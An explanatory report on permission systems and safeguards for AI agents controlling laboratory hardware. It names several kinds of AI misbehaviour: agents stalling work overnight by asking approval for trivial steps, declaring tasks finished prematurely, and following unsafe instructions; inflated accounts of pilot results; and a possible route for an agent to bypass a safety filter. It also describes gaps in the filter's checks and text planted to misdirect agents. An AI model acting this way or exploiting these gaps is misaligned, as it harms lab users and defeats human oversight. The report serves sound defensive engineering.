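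QuEra, which builds quantum computers that use individual atoms, gave its agent a different kind of authority by letting it write a script that corrects a laser's frequency without human help. The lasers that control the atoms must stay at an exact frequency. A disturbance can shift one to a nearby frequency where it is stable and appears to be working, and an expert needs five to ten minutes to bring it back. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how the agent, Claude, wrote the script while working on a dedicated test rig with about $700,000 of equipment.

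noze describes the development as a cycle of four roles, each filled by a fresh copy of Claude. One proposed an improvement, one wrote it into the script, one ran it on the real laser, and one read the log and decided what to change. The cycle ran hundreds of times overnight with nobody present. The finished script reads the instruments, works out what kind of disturbance has occurred and chooses a recovery to match. It reports success only after an independent check of the wavelength.

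QuEra then tested the script on seven kinds of disturbance, a hundred times each. It recovered the laser 695 times out of 700, taking between 0.9 and 14 seconds. All five failures had the same cause in the test rig, and the script correctly reported each one. The laser also slipped by itself 43 times during the pilot, and the system recovered it every time.

No language model was running in those 700 trials, so they measure the reliability of a fixed program, not the failure rate of an agent that controls a laser directly. They are still good evidence for using a fixed program. None of the trials produced a false report of success, so the true rate of such reports for these disturbances is probably below about 1 in 230, and an engineer can read the script to see why.

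The agent has broad permission to act, but only on a test rig, while the script has a narrow permission that can extend to live machines once people have reviewed and tested the script. A microfluidic lab could use a spare chip and plain solvent as its test rig, much as Bai and colleagues' agent ran its first physical trials on RoboChem-Flex with the lamp off.

A permission for code should state the exact version of the file, the devices the code may use, the readings at which it must stop, and an expiry date. Without these, a script that clears a clog by raising the pressure might still be running months later, on a weaker chip that someone has since installed. QuEra's *Teaching AI Helpers the House Rules* compares an agent to a strong engineer who has just joined the team, and asks what should happen before the agent works on the code that controls the company's machines. Few companies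 would let even a talented new engineer release such code without a colleague's review.

In its press release on the pilot, QuEra (2026) states that engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof. Since hundreds of trials ran overnight, at least some of that review must have come after the laser had moved. Reviewing afterwards is reasonable where a bad trial is easy to undo. In a second project, the agent tuned the twelve settings that hold the laser steady. It tried about 12,500 combinations, and whenever one made the laser lose its frequency, the system detected this and restored the previous settings. An agent running a microfluidic chip can have this freedom only while the chip contains nothing valuable, because restoring the settings does not bring back a spent sample.

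elmerdata.ai compared the partners' own reports of these pilots with the versions Anthropic published and found several differences.

| Subject | Partner's report | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Time QuEra spent on its earlier, hand-written script | Two to three weeks | Several months |
| Reduction in noise after the agent tuned QuEra's laser | Fivefold | About tenfold |
| How Tetsuwan Scientific, a lab automation company, removed bubbles from a sample | A person carried it to a centrifuge and back | The agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands |
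| Tests in which Tetsuwan's model of pipetting beat the manufacturer's data sheet | 33 of 45 | 31 of 45 |

The two noise figures may describe different quantities, since the tenfold one refers to the error signal in the laser's control loop. None of the differences affects the result of 695 out of 700. But the first makes the agent's advantage over human programmers look several times larger, and the third changes who was in control, because a person who has to carry a sample across the room can look at it and refuse to carry it.

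### A token for every call

The most thorough published permission system for an agent that writes its own code comes from a trapped-ion laboratory, where electric fields hold charged atoms in a vacuum and lasers control them. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Opus 4.8 to such an experiment at Duke University. The agent could write any experiment in Python, but only the safety filter, a separate program that contains no language model, had the authority to run one.

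The agent can connect only to the filter, which handles each script as follows:

1. The agent submits the script as a tool call.
2. The filter scans the code for forbidden functions, such as those that run commands on the host computer.
3. A simulator on another computer runs the script with software models in place of the instruments, and lists every operation that the real hardware would perform.
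4. The filter compares each operation with limits that the operator has set for that device, such as a maximum voltage or a range of frequencies.
5. If every operation is within its limits, the filter issues a token for that call, and the script can run. If any operation exceeds a limit, the filter blocks the call. If the simulation cannot give a clear answer, the filter blocks the call and refers it to a person.

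The token is valid for only one call with exactly those contents, even if the agent submits two at once. Even a well-meaning agent might correct a typing error after approval and in doing so change a voltage from 1.0 to 10. In Wang and colleagues' system, the corrected script needs its own simulated run and token.

The agent needs a token from a person for some actions. For example, switching off the field that holds the ions loses all of them, and the operator has to reload the trap. The agent also needs a person's token to use instruments that the simulator does not model, such as the waveform generator it used to cancel magnetic interference from the mains supply. A person's token can carry a quota, so that one approval covers several uses. It stays valid across sessions, and the operator can revoke it at any time.

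Wang and colleagues withhold the most hazardous equipment from the agent in two ways. The filter's configuration marks the valve that admits oxygen to the vacuum chamber as denied, so any script that operates it fails the check. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap has a power supply on a separate cable, and the agent has no interface to it. The second method is stronger because it does not depend on the filter working correctly. A hand-turned pressure regulator, like the ones on Brower and colleagues' valve controller, gives a microfluidic lab the same protection.

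A filter that often blocks good work gives people a reason to bypass it. Wang and colleagues therefore tested theirs on 631 realistic calibration scripts, and it approved all of them. By the same reasoning as for an agent's dangerous errors, a false rejection rate above about 1 in 210 is unlikely for scripts of this kind. The filter might wrongly reject more unusual experiments more often. In separate adversarial tests, it rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, but Wang and colleagues conclude that it needs strengthening before it could resist a determined attacker.

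The agent could still do a lot of useful work under these restrictions. From short instructions, it built a five-stage calibration routine, including a stage that cooled the ions' motion almost to the physical limit. It also reduced magnetic interference enough for the ion's quantum state to last almost ten times as long, but it needed repeated advice from the operator to do so.

That advice is relevant to permissions because the filter does not check whether an experiment makes sense. The agent in that campaign kept adjusting two settings after they had stopped helping, and it repeatedly declared the work finished too early. The same model solved the individual problems when the researchers later presented them in a fresh conversation. Every script could have been within its voltage limits while the experiment made no progress, so a token should never count as approval of the science.

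Of the items listed earlier, the system handles actions, devices, ranges and authority well. Its quotas limit the number of calls, but a chip would also need a limit on microlitres of liquid.

### Where a simulated run stops protecting

The operator has to declare each device and its limits to the filter. Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about what happens if the operator leaves one out. In their description of the design, a script that uses a device without configured limits goes to a person for review, but in their list of the filter's boundaries, undeclared channels are out of scope and pass. A laboratory that copies the system should test this by adding a harmless device, such as an indicator lamp, without declaring it. If a script can turn on the lamp without review, it could also turn on a pump that the operator forgot to declare.

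The simulator also has to supply a made-up result for every measurement. In Wang and colleagues' version, the light detector always reads zero, so if a script takes one action after a dark reading and another after a bright one, the simulator checks only the first action. The automatic check therefore covers only scripts whose operations do not depend on measurements. This is a mild restriction for their calibrations, which fix every operation in advance.

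It would be a severe one on a chip, where scripts routinely wait for a droplet to arrive or stop a pump when the pressure rises. A script with ten yes-or-no readings has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths. With one such reading for each of AlphaFlow's twenty injections, there are about a million. A loop that repeats until a sensor changes, such as one that pushes washing liquid through a channel until the outlet runs clear, has no fixed number of paths. If the simulated sensor always reads "clear", the loop ends after one push, but on a real chip with a dirty sensor window it might never end.

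The valve preconditions described earlier would help, because software that checks each command as it arrives gives the same protection on every path. But checking commands one at a time would not stop the wash from running until the bottle was empty. A limit on the total wash volume would end the loop. The simulated run would still be useful, because it can show before the start that a script needs 600 microlitres when the permission allows 400.

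An approval can also stay valid after the limits it was based on have changed. When a script passes, the filter stores a fingerprint of its contents and skips the simulation if the agent submits an identical script. The stored approval does not expire. Suppose a chemist lowers a pressure limit from 1.8 to 1.2 bar because a new chip is fragile. A script that passed last week at 1.6 bar would still run unless the chemist also cancelled its approval. Wang and colleagues leave cancelling approvals to the operator, because repeating every simulation after each change would be too slow during routine tuning. It might be quicker to store the script's list of operations with the fingerprint, so that the software could check the list against the new limits without repeating the simulation.

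Finally, the filter checks each script by the commands in it and relies on earlier reviews to cover anything an earlier script left on. This would not work for valves. One script might end with reagent A flowing to waste, and the next might open reagent B. Each script is acceptable if every inlet is closed when it starts, but run in sequence they mix the reagents. On a chip, the simulation should start from the valves' actual positions.

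### Approving each step or approving a budget

Requiring approval for every action is the simplest way to keep a person in control, but it can waste most of the time that automation is supposed to save. At QuEra, Claude often stopped to ask before doing anything it judged even slightly risky, and according to noze, some experiments stayed paused all night. The company still prefers too much caution to too little.

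If a lab needs one person's approval for every step and that person works 40 hours a week, it will stand idle for 76 per cent of the week, even if replies are instant. Reviewing each of AlphaFlow's 920 injections for 30 seconds would take nearly eight hours, and the reviewer would probably not still be reading carefully by the end. Therac-25 operators pressed a key to continue so often that it became routine. There seem to be no published measurements of how well people review an agent's requests in a laboratory. However, elmerdata.ai also warns against approval by reflex, and argues that reviewers need the relevant evidence, enough time to evaluate it and a real ability to refuse.

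Waiting for an answer also does more harm on a chip than on a laser bench, where an idle laser can stay idle until morning. On a chip, liquid over a heater keeps reacting and cells keep using up their medium. The agent should ask when the experiment can pause safely, such as before the reagents mix. Each request should have a deadline and a default action. If nobody replies within 20 minutes, for instance, the software might cancel the injection and keep the medium flowing.

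At QuEra, the agent itself judged which actions were risky enough to need approval. It erred on the side of caution, but another agent might not. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when they read about a situation and described what they would do. They did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situation, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The tests were designed to expose failures, so the figures are not everyday rates. The results still suggest that an agent may fail to ask because it has not recognised the danger, and that software outside the agent should decide when it must ask.

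One option is to give the agent a budget. elmerdata.ai recommends approving a procedure and a quantity of resources in advance, and asking a person only about meaningful departures. For the Carnegie Mellon experiment, the budget might have been two plates of the same substance, with a top concentration between 50 and 200 micrograms per millilitre. The agent could then have done everything it did without asking, but it would have had to ask before using a third plate or replacing the dye.

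The main weakness of a budget is that an agent can use it all on one mistake. The 400 microlitres of drug solution in the weekend example would last less than seven minutes if the agent kept repeating a failed injection, as the agent in Genentech's pilot kept retrying in a well full of bubbles. Two more rules would limit the damage. The agent could use no more than 80 microlitres in any hour, and it would have to ask a person after two failures of the same step. The count also has to be accurate when several agents or scripts share one supply. If two of them check how much is left at the same moment, each may find the same 10 microlitres and try to use them. Software can prevent this by reserving the liquid before either injection starts.

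Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation software, demonstrated an option between a fixed budget and a human reviewer. When someone had left a plate in the wrong slot, its scheduling program requested a diagnosis and a recovery plan from Claude, assessed the plan, and rescheduled the run without an operator. This avoids the overnight wait, and the model does not approve its own plan. The protection depends on how good the scheduling program's rules are, and a rule about where plates belong is simpler than one about whether a sample is worth keeping.

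For most work on a chip, giving the agent a budget is better than requiring approval for every step, because the reviewer then gets few enough requests to consider each one properly. Step-by-step approval is justified when an action is irreversible and the loss would matter to someone. The table shows how this applies to the cell experiment.

| What the agent wants to do | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
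| Read the temperature, or practise on a spare chip with plain solvent | No approval, within the device's limits |
| Repeat a failed injection, or choose the next dose | A budget approved before the run |
| Use the last chip of cells, or change which groups the experiment compares | A person approves each request |
| Install a script that will run without the agent | A person approves the exact version |
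| Raise the supply pressure, or reset a cut-out | No connection, so a person has to do it by hand |

The arrangement also depends on the laboratory. A group with a hundred spare chips could put the last chip of cells in the second row, and a group with an unusually expensive drug might want a person to approve each dose.

### What the laboratory may make

None of these limits would stop an agent from making a poison at a safe pressure and within its budget, so permission to make a product has to be separate from permission to run the equipment. The laboratory has to screen each request and its reagents before approving it.

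A language model can do some of this screening. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that people with harmful aims can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Partly for this reason, Claude Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries at launch. This was a blunt measure, because most people who ask a model about biology have legitimate reasons. Refusals also depend on the model controlling the laboratory, so a laboratory that switches models may lose them. It therefore needs its own screen that stays in place whichever model it uses.

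Such a screen can work much like a token valid only for exact contents. The permission would name the product, the reagents, the largest quantity and the requester. If the agent later proposed substituting a reagent, the permission would no longer match and the request would go back for review. The reviewer should be someone other than the requester, because one risk is that the requester intends harm.

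A list of forbidden products is useful but incomplete, because a self-driving lab may be looking for compounds that nobody has made before. A list of permitted products would rule out most discovery. A practical compromise is to approve a family of compounds for each campaign and send anything outside it to a chemist, who can consider what is known about similar substances. Some harmful compounds will still look harmless before testing, so each approval should also allow only a small quantity until someone has tested the product.

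A screen runs only when someone proposes a new product or reagent, far less often than a camera that checks for hazards every minute, so a much higher false-alarm rate is acceptable. If a laboratory proposes 200 products a year and the screen wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, a chemist has ten extra cases to review. The screen can therefore be strict, as long as the chemist's answer does not take weeks.

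Microfluidic hardware makes part of the job easier. AlphaFlow could choose among only four liquids, so whoever connected the bottles had already limited what it could make. Wang and colleagues' disconnected oven provided the same kind of protection. A natural time for a check is when someone connects a new bottle. If the agent can order chemicals and a robot can load them, this protection disappears, and the orders then need screening as well.

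How often a laboratory has to review its experiments depends on what its controller can change. An optimiser that adjusts the temperature and flow rate of one reaction might need only one review, provided the reviewer considers which by-products could form across the whole range of settings. An agent that chooses its own reagents needs a review for every new combination.

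## Who can change the limits, sensors and records

The 400-microlitre budget in the weekend cell experiment depends on a record of how much drug solution the pump has delivered. An agent that can edit this record could restore its own budget by accident, for instance by deleting what look like duplicate entries. The software would still enforce the limit, but against the wrong total.

A pressure limit depends on a stored threshold, a sensor, a calibration that converts the sensor's signal into a pressure, a device list that identifies the pump to stop, and firmware that compares the pressure with the threshold. Many limits also need a clock or a log. A limit is independent of the controller only if the controller cannot alter anything the limit depends on. IEC 61511 likewise treats programming access as a threat to independence. Even without bad intentions, an agent with write access can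 disable a safeguard while trying to fix something else.

### Stored thresholds

It is easy to get a threshold wrong by mixing up units. Suppose a driver stops a pump at 1.8 bar, and an agent converting a configuration file to kilopascals changes the value to 180. If the device still interprets the number in bar, the limit becomes 180 bar and no longer protects the chip, but nothing will look wrong until a channel blocks.

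Making the file read-only helps only if the agent cannot make it writable again, and an agent with administrator rights on the same computer can. It is safer to keep the threshold on a separate controller that accepts no changes over the network, or to use a pressure switch that a person sets by hand.

The agent can still have a setting of its own. The software can store one value from a person and one from the agent, and apply the lower:

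P_limit = min(P_person, P_agent)

If the person sets the limit at 1.8 bar, the agent can lower it to 1.2 bar for a fragile chip, but an entry of 180 has no effect.

### Recalibrating a pressure sensor

Calibration is a harder case, because recalibrating a sensor is ordinary laboratory work. Sensors drift and foul, so someone has to correct them during a long campaign. But each correction also changes the true pressure at which the safeguard acts. A simple calibration gives

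reading = g × (P − z)

where P is the true pressure, g is the gain (1 if the calibration is correct) and z is the pressure that the sensor treats as zero. If the software stops the pump at a reading of 1.8 bar, the true pressure at that moment is

P = 1.8/g + z

The table applies this to the illustrative chip, which runs at 1.5 bar and fails at 2 bar.

| Calibration | g | z | True pressure at which the pump stops | Result |
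|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 1.8 bar | The chip survives a blockage |
| The agent sets the zero with 0.3 bar trapped in the tubing | 1 | 0.3 bar | 2.1 bar | The chip fails first |
| The reference gauge reads 20 per cent low | 0.8 | 0 | 2.25 bar | The chip fails first |
| The reference gauge reads 25 per cent high | 1.25 | 0 | 1.44 bar | The pump stops in normal running |

People can easily set the zero too early, because stretched tubing can stay under pressure after the pump has stopped. The case in the last row can also be dangerous, because it gives people a reason to raise the threshold. If someone raises it to 2.2 bar to keep the experiment going, and a colleague later corrects the calibration, the pump won't stop until the true pressure reaches 2.2 bar.

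Giving the measurement and the safeguard separate sensors works better than forbidding recalibration, since a sensor that drifts also moves the trip point. The agent can then recalibrate the sensor it uses for data, while the safeguard uses a mechanical pressure switch or a sensor that only a person can recalibrate. If both sensors give readings, software can also compare them. After the mistake with the trapped pressure, the readings would differ by 0.3 bar, which would reveal the error before any channel blocked. The comparison can't reveal such an error if the agent calibrates one sensor against the other, because they will then agree even when both are wrong.

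*Dilution with Digital Microfluidic Biochips* (2019) warns that each component added for sensing and control may become another source of failure, which would include a second sensor. If either sensor can stop the pump by itself, though, a false high reading will only cause an unnecessary stop.

A laboratory with only one sensor could let the agent correct the gain by up to 2 per cent and require a person for anything larger. However, six corrections of 2 per cent in the same direction would move the trip point from 1.8 to 2.03 bar. The software should therefore measure the change from the last calibration that a person checked, not from the most recent calibration.

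### Limits taken from a conversation

A Model Hardware Standard driver can take its safety limits from a user's conversation with an agent, but Anthropic does not say who checks the resulting file.

Interviewing researchers is a sensible way for the agent to collect unwritten knowledge, but a casual remark can end up looking like an official limit. A researcher asked for the maximum pressure might say "about two bar", remembering the pressure at which the last chip split. Another might say "ten bar", which is right for the pump but wrong for the chip. The agent can ask follow-up questions, but it can't independently confirm the answers.

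Someone other than the person who gave the interview should check the values, since people tend to miss their own mistakes. The checker can compare each value with a data sheet or test record, which the file should cite next to the value. Next, someone replaces the chip with a plug, slowly raises the pressure and confirms that the pump stops at 1.8 bar. This physical test also shows whether anything enforces the limit.

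Missing limits are harder to spot than wrong ones. A list of required entries for each type of device would help, and the driver could reject every write command until all the entries were filled in. The agent that runs the experiments should be able to read the finished file but not change it. If someone later edits an answer and the driver produces a new file, the changed values need another check.

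### Device lists and clocks

A correct limit gives no protection if it applies to the wrong device. For example, pump 2 might hold a drug and pump 3 fresh medium. If an agent swaps their names while reconnecting them after a communication failure, each later command will stay within the limits for the pump it names, but the cells will receive a continuous flow of the drug.

Tying each limit to the manufacturer's serial number prevents this, as long as the agent cannot edit the number. The list should stay fixed during a run. A device that an agent discovers through the Model Hardware Standard should have no permissions until a person approves it. A serial number does not show which bottle someone has connected, so a person should run each pump briefly after any change to the plumbing to see which liquid moves.

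Clocks affect any limit that involves time. In the cell experiment, the agent may inject at most 80 microlitres of drug solution in any hour. If it corrects the computer's clock by moving it forward an hour, the software might treat the latest injections as an hour old and allow another 80 microlitres at once. Moving the clock back would extend a permission that expires on Monday morning.

The controller can time short intervals with a counter that starts at power-on and that no command can set. It must also save the hourly total, or a restart would clear it. To check expiry dates, the controller needs the current date, which it can get from a time server outside the agent's control. A watchdog needs its own timer because it has to act even if the main computer has frozen.

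### Firmware and logs

An agent might update a device's firmware to fix a communication fault and unintentionally restore the factory's higher pressure limit. In *Security Implications of Cyberphysical Flow-based Microfluidic Biochips*, Tang, Ibrahim and colleagues studied a commercial instrument that uses on-chip valves to analyse DNA. It had USB, serial and Ethernet ports, and its control software was on a removable memory card. They were concerned about intruders, but an agent connected to an unsecured port could also install the wrong software by mistake.

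The laboratory can lock the case, disconnect the update port, or choose devices that accept new firmware only while someone holds a button. After each update, someone should test the trip again, as they would after rebuilding the apparatus.

Logs need a different kind of protection because the agent has to be able to add to them. *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop* (Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues, 2024) mentions the difficulty of preserving data while allowing necessary corrections. An append-only log can do both. A separate computer accepts new entries but has no command for changing or deleting old ones, so a correction is a new entry that refers to the mistaken one.

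Each entry can also include a fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, it will no longer match the fingerprint in the next one, unless they recalculate every later fingerprint. Periodically storing a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere exposes that recalculation too.

An append-only log also preserves false entries, so the record of how much liquid a pump has delivered should come from a flow sensor or the pump's controller, not from the agent's own account.

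### Detecting tampering on the chip

Much of the security research on microfluidic hardware concerns digital microfluidic chips, which move droplets across a grid of electrodes instead of through channels. A droplet moves towards a neighbouring electrode with a higher voltage, so the sequence of voltages determines which droplets meet.

*Secure Randomized Checkpointing for Digital Microfluidic Biochips* (Tang, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2017) assumes that an intruder can change this sequence and knows the position of every fixed check. It also assumes that the operator is honest and that nobody has interfered with the samples, the camera or the defence itself.

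One defence is a second processor, physically separate from the chip's controller, with its own copy of the protocol and its own warning light. At each checkpoint, it compares a camera image of one electrode with the protocol and alerts the operator if a droplet is missing or is present where there should be none.

A low-cost processor cannot check every electrode all the time, so it chooses some at random. If it checks k of the s electrodes at a time, and does this in a fraction c of the time steps, an unauthorised droplet that travels for L steps escapes detection with probability

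(1 − ck/s)^L

In the simulations, the processor could check 20 electrodes per step. Tang and colleagues also tried assigning some of those checks to fixed positions beside the inlets, where an extra droplet would have to enter.

| Simulated test | Electrodes | Detected with random checks only | Detected with random and fixed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test for heart attacks | 1,038 | 8% | 51% |
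| Copying DNA | About 194 | 34% | 55% |

These rates are low partly because each type of check was active only half the time, to save power. Tang and colleagues note that a fixed check active at every step would have caught the extra droplet in the DNA test immediately. The limit of 20 also came from the speed of a mid-range microcontroller. By their timings, a processor about 25 times as fast could check all 1,038 electrodes at every step. Such a processor would be a small expense for most self-driving labs.

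Random checks are mainly useful against someone who is trying to avoid detection. An agent that makes an honest mistake has no reason to avoid a fixed check, so constantly monitoring the inlets would be a better use of limited computing power. On a chip with valves, the equivalent would be a flow sensor at each reagent inlet, connected to a separate controller.

*How Secure are Checkpoint-based Defenses in Digital Microfluidic Biochips?* (Shayan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2020) replaces these probabilities with a proof. Its program searches all possible droplet movements for a sequence that passes every check but still spoils the result. If it finds one, it adds checks to catch it and searches again. When no such sequence remains, the plan is secure against the kinds of tampering in the model. For four protocols, this took 34 to 63 per cent of the checks needed to watch every droplet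 and inlet at every step. *Execution of Provably Secure Assays on MEDA Biochips to Thwart Attacks* (Liang, Shayan and colleagues) instead uses a newer type of chip that can sense droplets itself.

The proof assumes that the chip has no faults and that the protocol makes no decisions during the run. Shayan and colleagues suggest preparing a separate set of checks for each possible path, which would be impractical for a script that responds to many readings.

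Both defences also rely on the second processor having a correct copy of the protocol, and Tang and colleagues warn that an intruder could alter that copy. Shayan and colleagues describe a processor with no network connection, which a person updates through a physical connector. This protects well against an intruder, but if an agent writes its own protocols and sends the same mistaken one to the controller and the second processor, every check will pass. A person could approve the second copy, or the processor could check rules that hold for every protocol, such as "reagents A and B never meet".

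Separate software cannot protect against every physical change. NYU CCS, a cybersecurity centre, reports research showing that someone could subtly alter a chip's valves during manufacture. A laboratory can reduce this risk by testing the closing pressure of a new chip's valves before using the chip.

### Text that misdirects an agent

Language models receive both instructions and data as text, and they cannot always tell them apart. An agent can therefore treat a sentence in a log, label or error message as an instruction from the operator. Agents will probably read more of this text in future. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues discuss using language models to extract information from notebooks and equipment logs, and *Interoperable Natural Language Interfaces for Self-Driving Labs via Model Context Protocol* describes a system that connects models to everything from single instruments to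 whole workflows.

Text can mislead an agent even if nobody meant it to. An error message might read "Pressure limit reached. Increase limit and retry", which could be good advice for a steel column, but following it would destroy a chip. A note telling staff to ignore pressure warnings from pump 2 might stay in the log for months after someone replaces the faulty sensor. An intruder could also plant misleading text, perhaps in a sample's name.

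Misleading text cannot affect a spring-loaded pressure switch, which responds only to the force of the liquid against the spring. It also cannot affect a program that compares a number with a fixed threshold. But if the agent can change the threshold, misleading text can still lead the agent to change it.

A filter for suspicious text might catch a planted instruction, but it would probably miss an outdated note written in good faith. It helps to show the agent the source and date of each message. No message should count as permission. Even if the log contains a note that the biologist has approved a larger dose, the pump should still require a token from the biologist.

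The agent can also pass the mistake on to a person. After reading the old note about pump 2, it might tell a chemist that the sensor is faulty and ask them to raise the limit. The request should include the readings from both sensors, so the chemist can judge the claim without relying on the agent's summary.

### What SiLA 2 and OPC UA LADS can express

Open standards for connecting laboratory instruments, including SiLA 2 and OPC UA LADS, existed before the Model Hardware Standard. Both give an agent some of the information it needs, but a lab that uses them still needs separate safeguards.

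The LADS specification, published by the OPC Foundation, describes remote users changing alarm limits, calibration values and set points, all through the same kind of remote control. A client with full write access could therefore change the set point, the sensor's calibration and the alarm that should detect a problem. The standard allows role-based permissions, but they are optional, and whoever builds the instrument's server decides how to set them. A laboratory should make alarm limits and calibration values read-only for the agent. It should also avoid attaching limits to the names of functional units, because LADS lets users edit those names.

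Hazards are harder to express in LADS, which has fields for the health of an instrument's components but leaves the description of samples and consumables to a possible later part. A laboratory will probably need its own convention for recording, for example, that pump 2 holds a flammable solvent.

According to CETONI's *SiLA 2 Add-on*, SiLA 2 organises a device's functions into "features", each describing one aspect of the device's behaviour. SLAS, a society for laboratory automation, lists core and extendable features. A manufacturer could therefore write a feature for pressure limits or chemical hazards, but if each wrote its own version, an agent might misinterpret some of them.

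A separate part of OPC UA carries safety messages between devices, but LADS does not list it among its required documents. *OPC Unified Architecture* also states that implementing this part does not turn a standard device into a safety device.

Both standards let a program lock a device so that two agents cannot control the same pump at once. SiLA 2 does this through its LockController feature, and SiLA's *WIP* (2021) includes a code example. LADS builds on a general device model that includes a similar lock. According to OPC Foundation's *Locking model*, the server should reject changes from other programs while one program holds the lock, although the others can usually still read the device's values. The lock expires after a period of inactivity, so an agent that takes too long to decide its next step could lose control of the pump during an experiment.

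If an agent holds the lock, the server may reject a stop command that a separate safety program sends through the same interface. The safety program therefore needs its own wire to a relay that cuts the pump's power.

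## Which safeguards carry over to agents, with a worked example

A relay that cuts a pump's power works whatever an agent does, but it protects only against hazards that the engineer who wired it foresaw. Classical interlocking assumes that engineers can list the hazards in advance, that a sensor can measure the dangerous quantity, that the equipment has a safe state and doesn't change after it is analysed, and that the controller doesn't test the limits of what it is allowed to do. *Safe-SDL* adds that traditional laboratory safety relies on a trained person being there to notice trouble. These assumptions become less reliable when an agent writes new procedures, an optimiser pushes settings towards their limits or a laboratory rebuilds itself.

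### What classical interlocking takes for granted

A hazard list based on physical quantities, such as pressure, applies to new procedures better than one based on the steps of existing procedures. New reagents are harder to cover because they can introduce hazards, such as toxic vapour, that no existing sensor detects.

Bai and colleagues describe a self-building laboratory that is meant to extend the list automatically. A "safety agent" invents dangerous situations, tests them in a simulation of the lab, and turns the results into limits that every physical command must satisfy. This could find hazards that a committee would miss, because a simulator can test far more cases than people can discuss. However, the collision checks cover only the shapes in the simulation, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that chemical hazards need further checks on the real equipment. They name only one language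 model in their methods, GPT-6 Astra, so the safety agent probably misses some of the same hazards as the agent whose plans it checks. Its limits are useful, but people still need to set their own.

An agent's reasoning cannot make up for a missing sensor either. Bai and colleagues' robot could insert objects precisely only after force and torque sensors detected contact that its cameras had missed. Rebuilding a lab can also make a good sensor useless. If an agent moves a pressure sensor from the pump's side of a valve to the outlet side, the sensor will read zero while pressure builds behind the closed valve.

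The equipment and its contents, not the controller, determine whether a safe state exists, so each new kind of procedure needs its own stop sequence. The software could block any run that lacks one, and the agent could test the sequence with plain solvent.

A self-building lab most obviously breaks the assumption that the equipment stays as engineers analysed it. In one of Bai and colleagues' demonstrations, the system designed a vial holder, printed it, and used a robot arm to press it into a device that lights and stirs samples. Limits do not change automatically when the equipment does. For example, the pumps on RoboChem-Flex have a specified limit of 1 millilitre per minute, which suits a tubing reactor that holds about 3.9 millilitres. If an agent connected one of them to the chip in the earlier example, which runs at 1.5 bar and fails at 2 bar, a blocked outlet at full pump speed would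 raise the pressure by 3.3 bar per second. The chip would split in 0.15 seconds instead of 2.5, even though the pump stayed within the driver limit that someone had checked.

Someone therefore has to retest the interlocks after an agent rebuilds the setup, just as they would after a person did. A robot arm that can install a holder can also knock a sensor loose, so the safety devices should be in a locked box or out of the arm's reach.

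The assumption about searching for the edge can fail even if the equipment never changes. An optimiser tends to favour settings that measurement error makes look better than they are. Suppose it must keep the pressure below 1.8 bar and tries 100 settings that all really produce 1.85 bar. If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 bar, the lowest of the 100 readings will on average be about 0.125 bar too low, at 1.725 bar, which is within the limit. The safety margin has to cover the largest error among all the settings tried, not the typical one. A mechanical switch's error is nearly the same every time, so trying more settings does not help the optimiser find a favourable one.

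An agent might also exceed its limits because someone asks it to. Bai and colleagues cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions, and conclude that limits must not rely on a model's refusal. Wang and colleagues likewise designed their filter for an agent that means well but makes mistakes or reads misleading text, so the filter works without the agent's cooperation. During the initial deployment, though, they kept a way to bypass the filter for their own use. An agent that is trying hard to finish a task might find such a bypass.

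Limits on pressure, heat and flow carry over to agents fairly well, provided someone checks them after every rebuild. Rules about order, materials and purpose go out of date much faster.

### Insulin pumps that accept outside commands

Automated insulin delivery uses a similar division of authority on a far larger scale than any laboratory has tried. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose. A sensor measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it through a thin tube under the skin. Too much insulin can cause seizures, coma or death, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, in which the blood becomes dangerously acidic.

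In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put infusion pumps and the algorithms that control them into separate legal categories. The FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) sets out what a pump must do by itself if it accepts external commands. Most of these requirements have a direct equivalent in a microfluidic lab.

| Requirement for the insulin pump | Equivalent for a syringe pump in a lab |
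|---|---|
| Detect blockages and air in the line, soon enough to matter, at every flow rate | A pressure switch and a bubble detector that someone has tested at the slowest and fastest flows |
| Keep operating safely when incoming data are out of bounds | Firmware that rejects an impossible flow rate |
| Keep treatment safe when communication fails, for example by returning to a preset rate | A stored stop sequence, or a steady flow of medium to living cells |
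| Record every dose, command, alarm, malfunction and lost connection | A count of delivered volume that the agent cannot edit |
| Show that every identified hazard has a control, and that each control works in the final design | A list of hazards with the date of the last test beside each one |

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) also requires the algorithm to handle lost communication and keep a log. The algorithm may command only pumps in the category above and take readings only from approved glucose sensors, unless the FDA accepts an alternative. A laboratory could copy this rule with little effort by letting its agent command only devices whose own limits someone has tested.

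The dosing algorithm and the pump are sometimes only legally separate. Medtronic puts its algorithm in the pump's firmware, according to a device description that Innolitics reproduces, and the FDA (2025) clearance for the Omnipod 5 algorithm describes it as installed on the pump. A single hardware fault could then disable both the algorithm and the pump. A safety program that shares a computer with an agent has the same weakness.

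Automated insulin dosing works well overall. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich et al., 2025) combined 11 trials with about 900 participants. Those with automated systems spent 11.5 percentage points more time in the target glucose range than those without, or nearly three extra hours a day. At night, when people are usually asleep and cannot make corrections themselves, the gain was 19.7 points.

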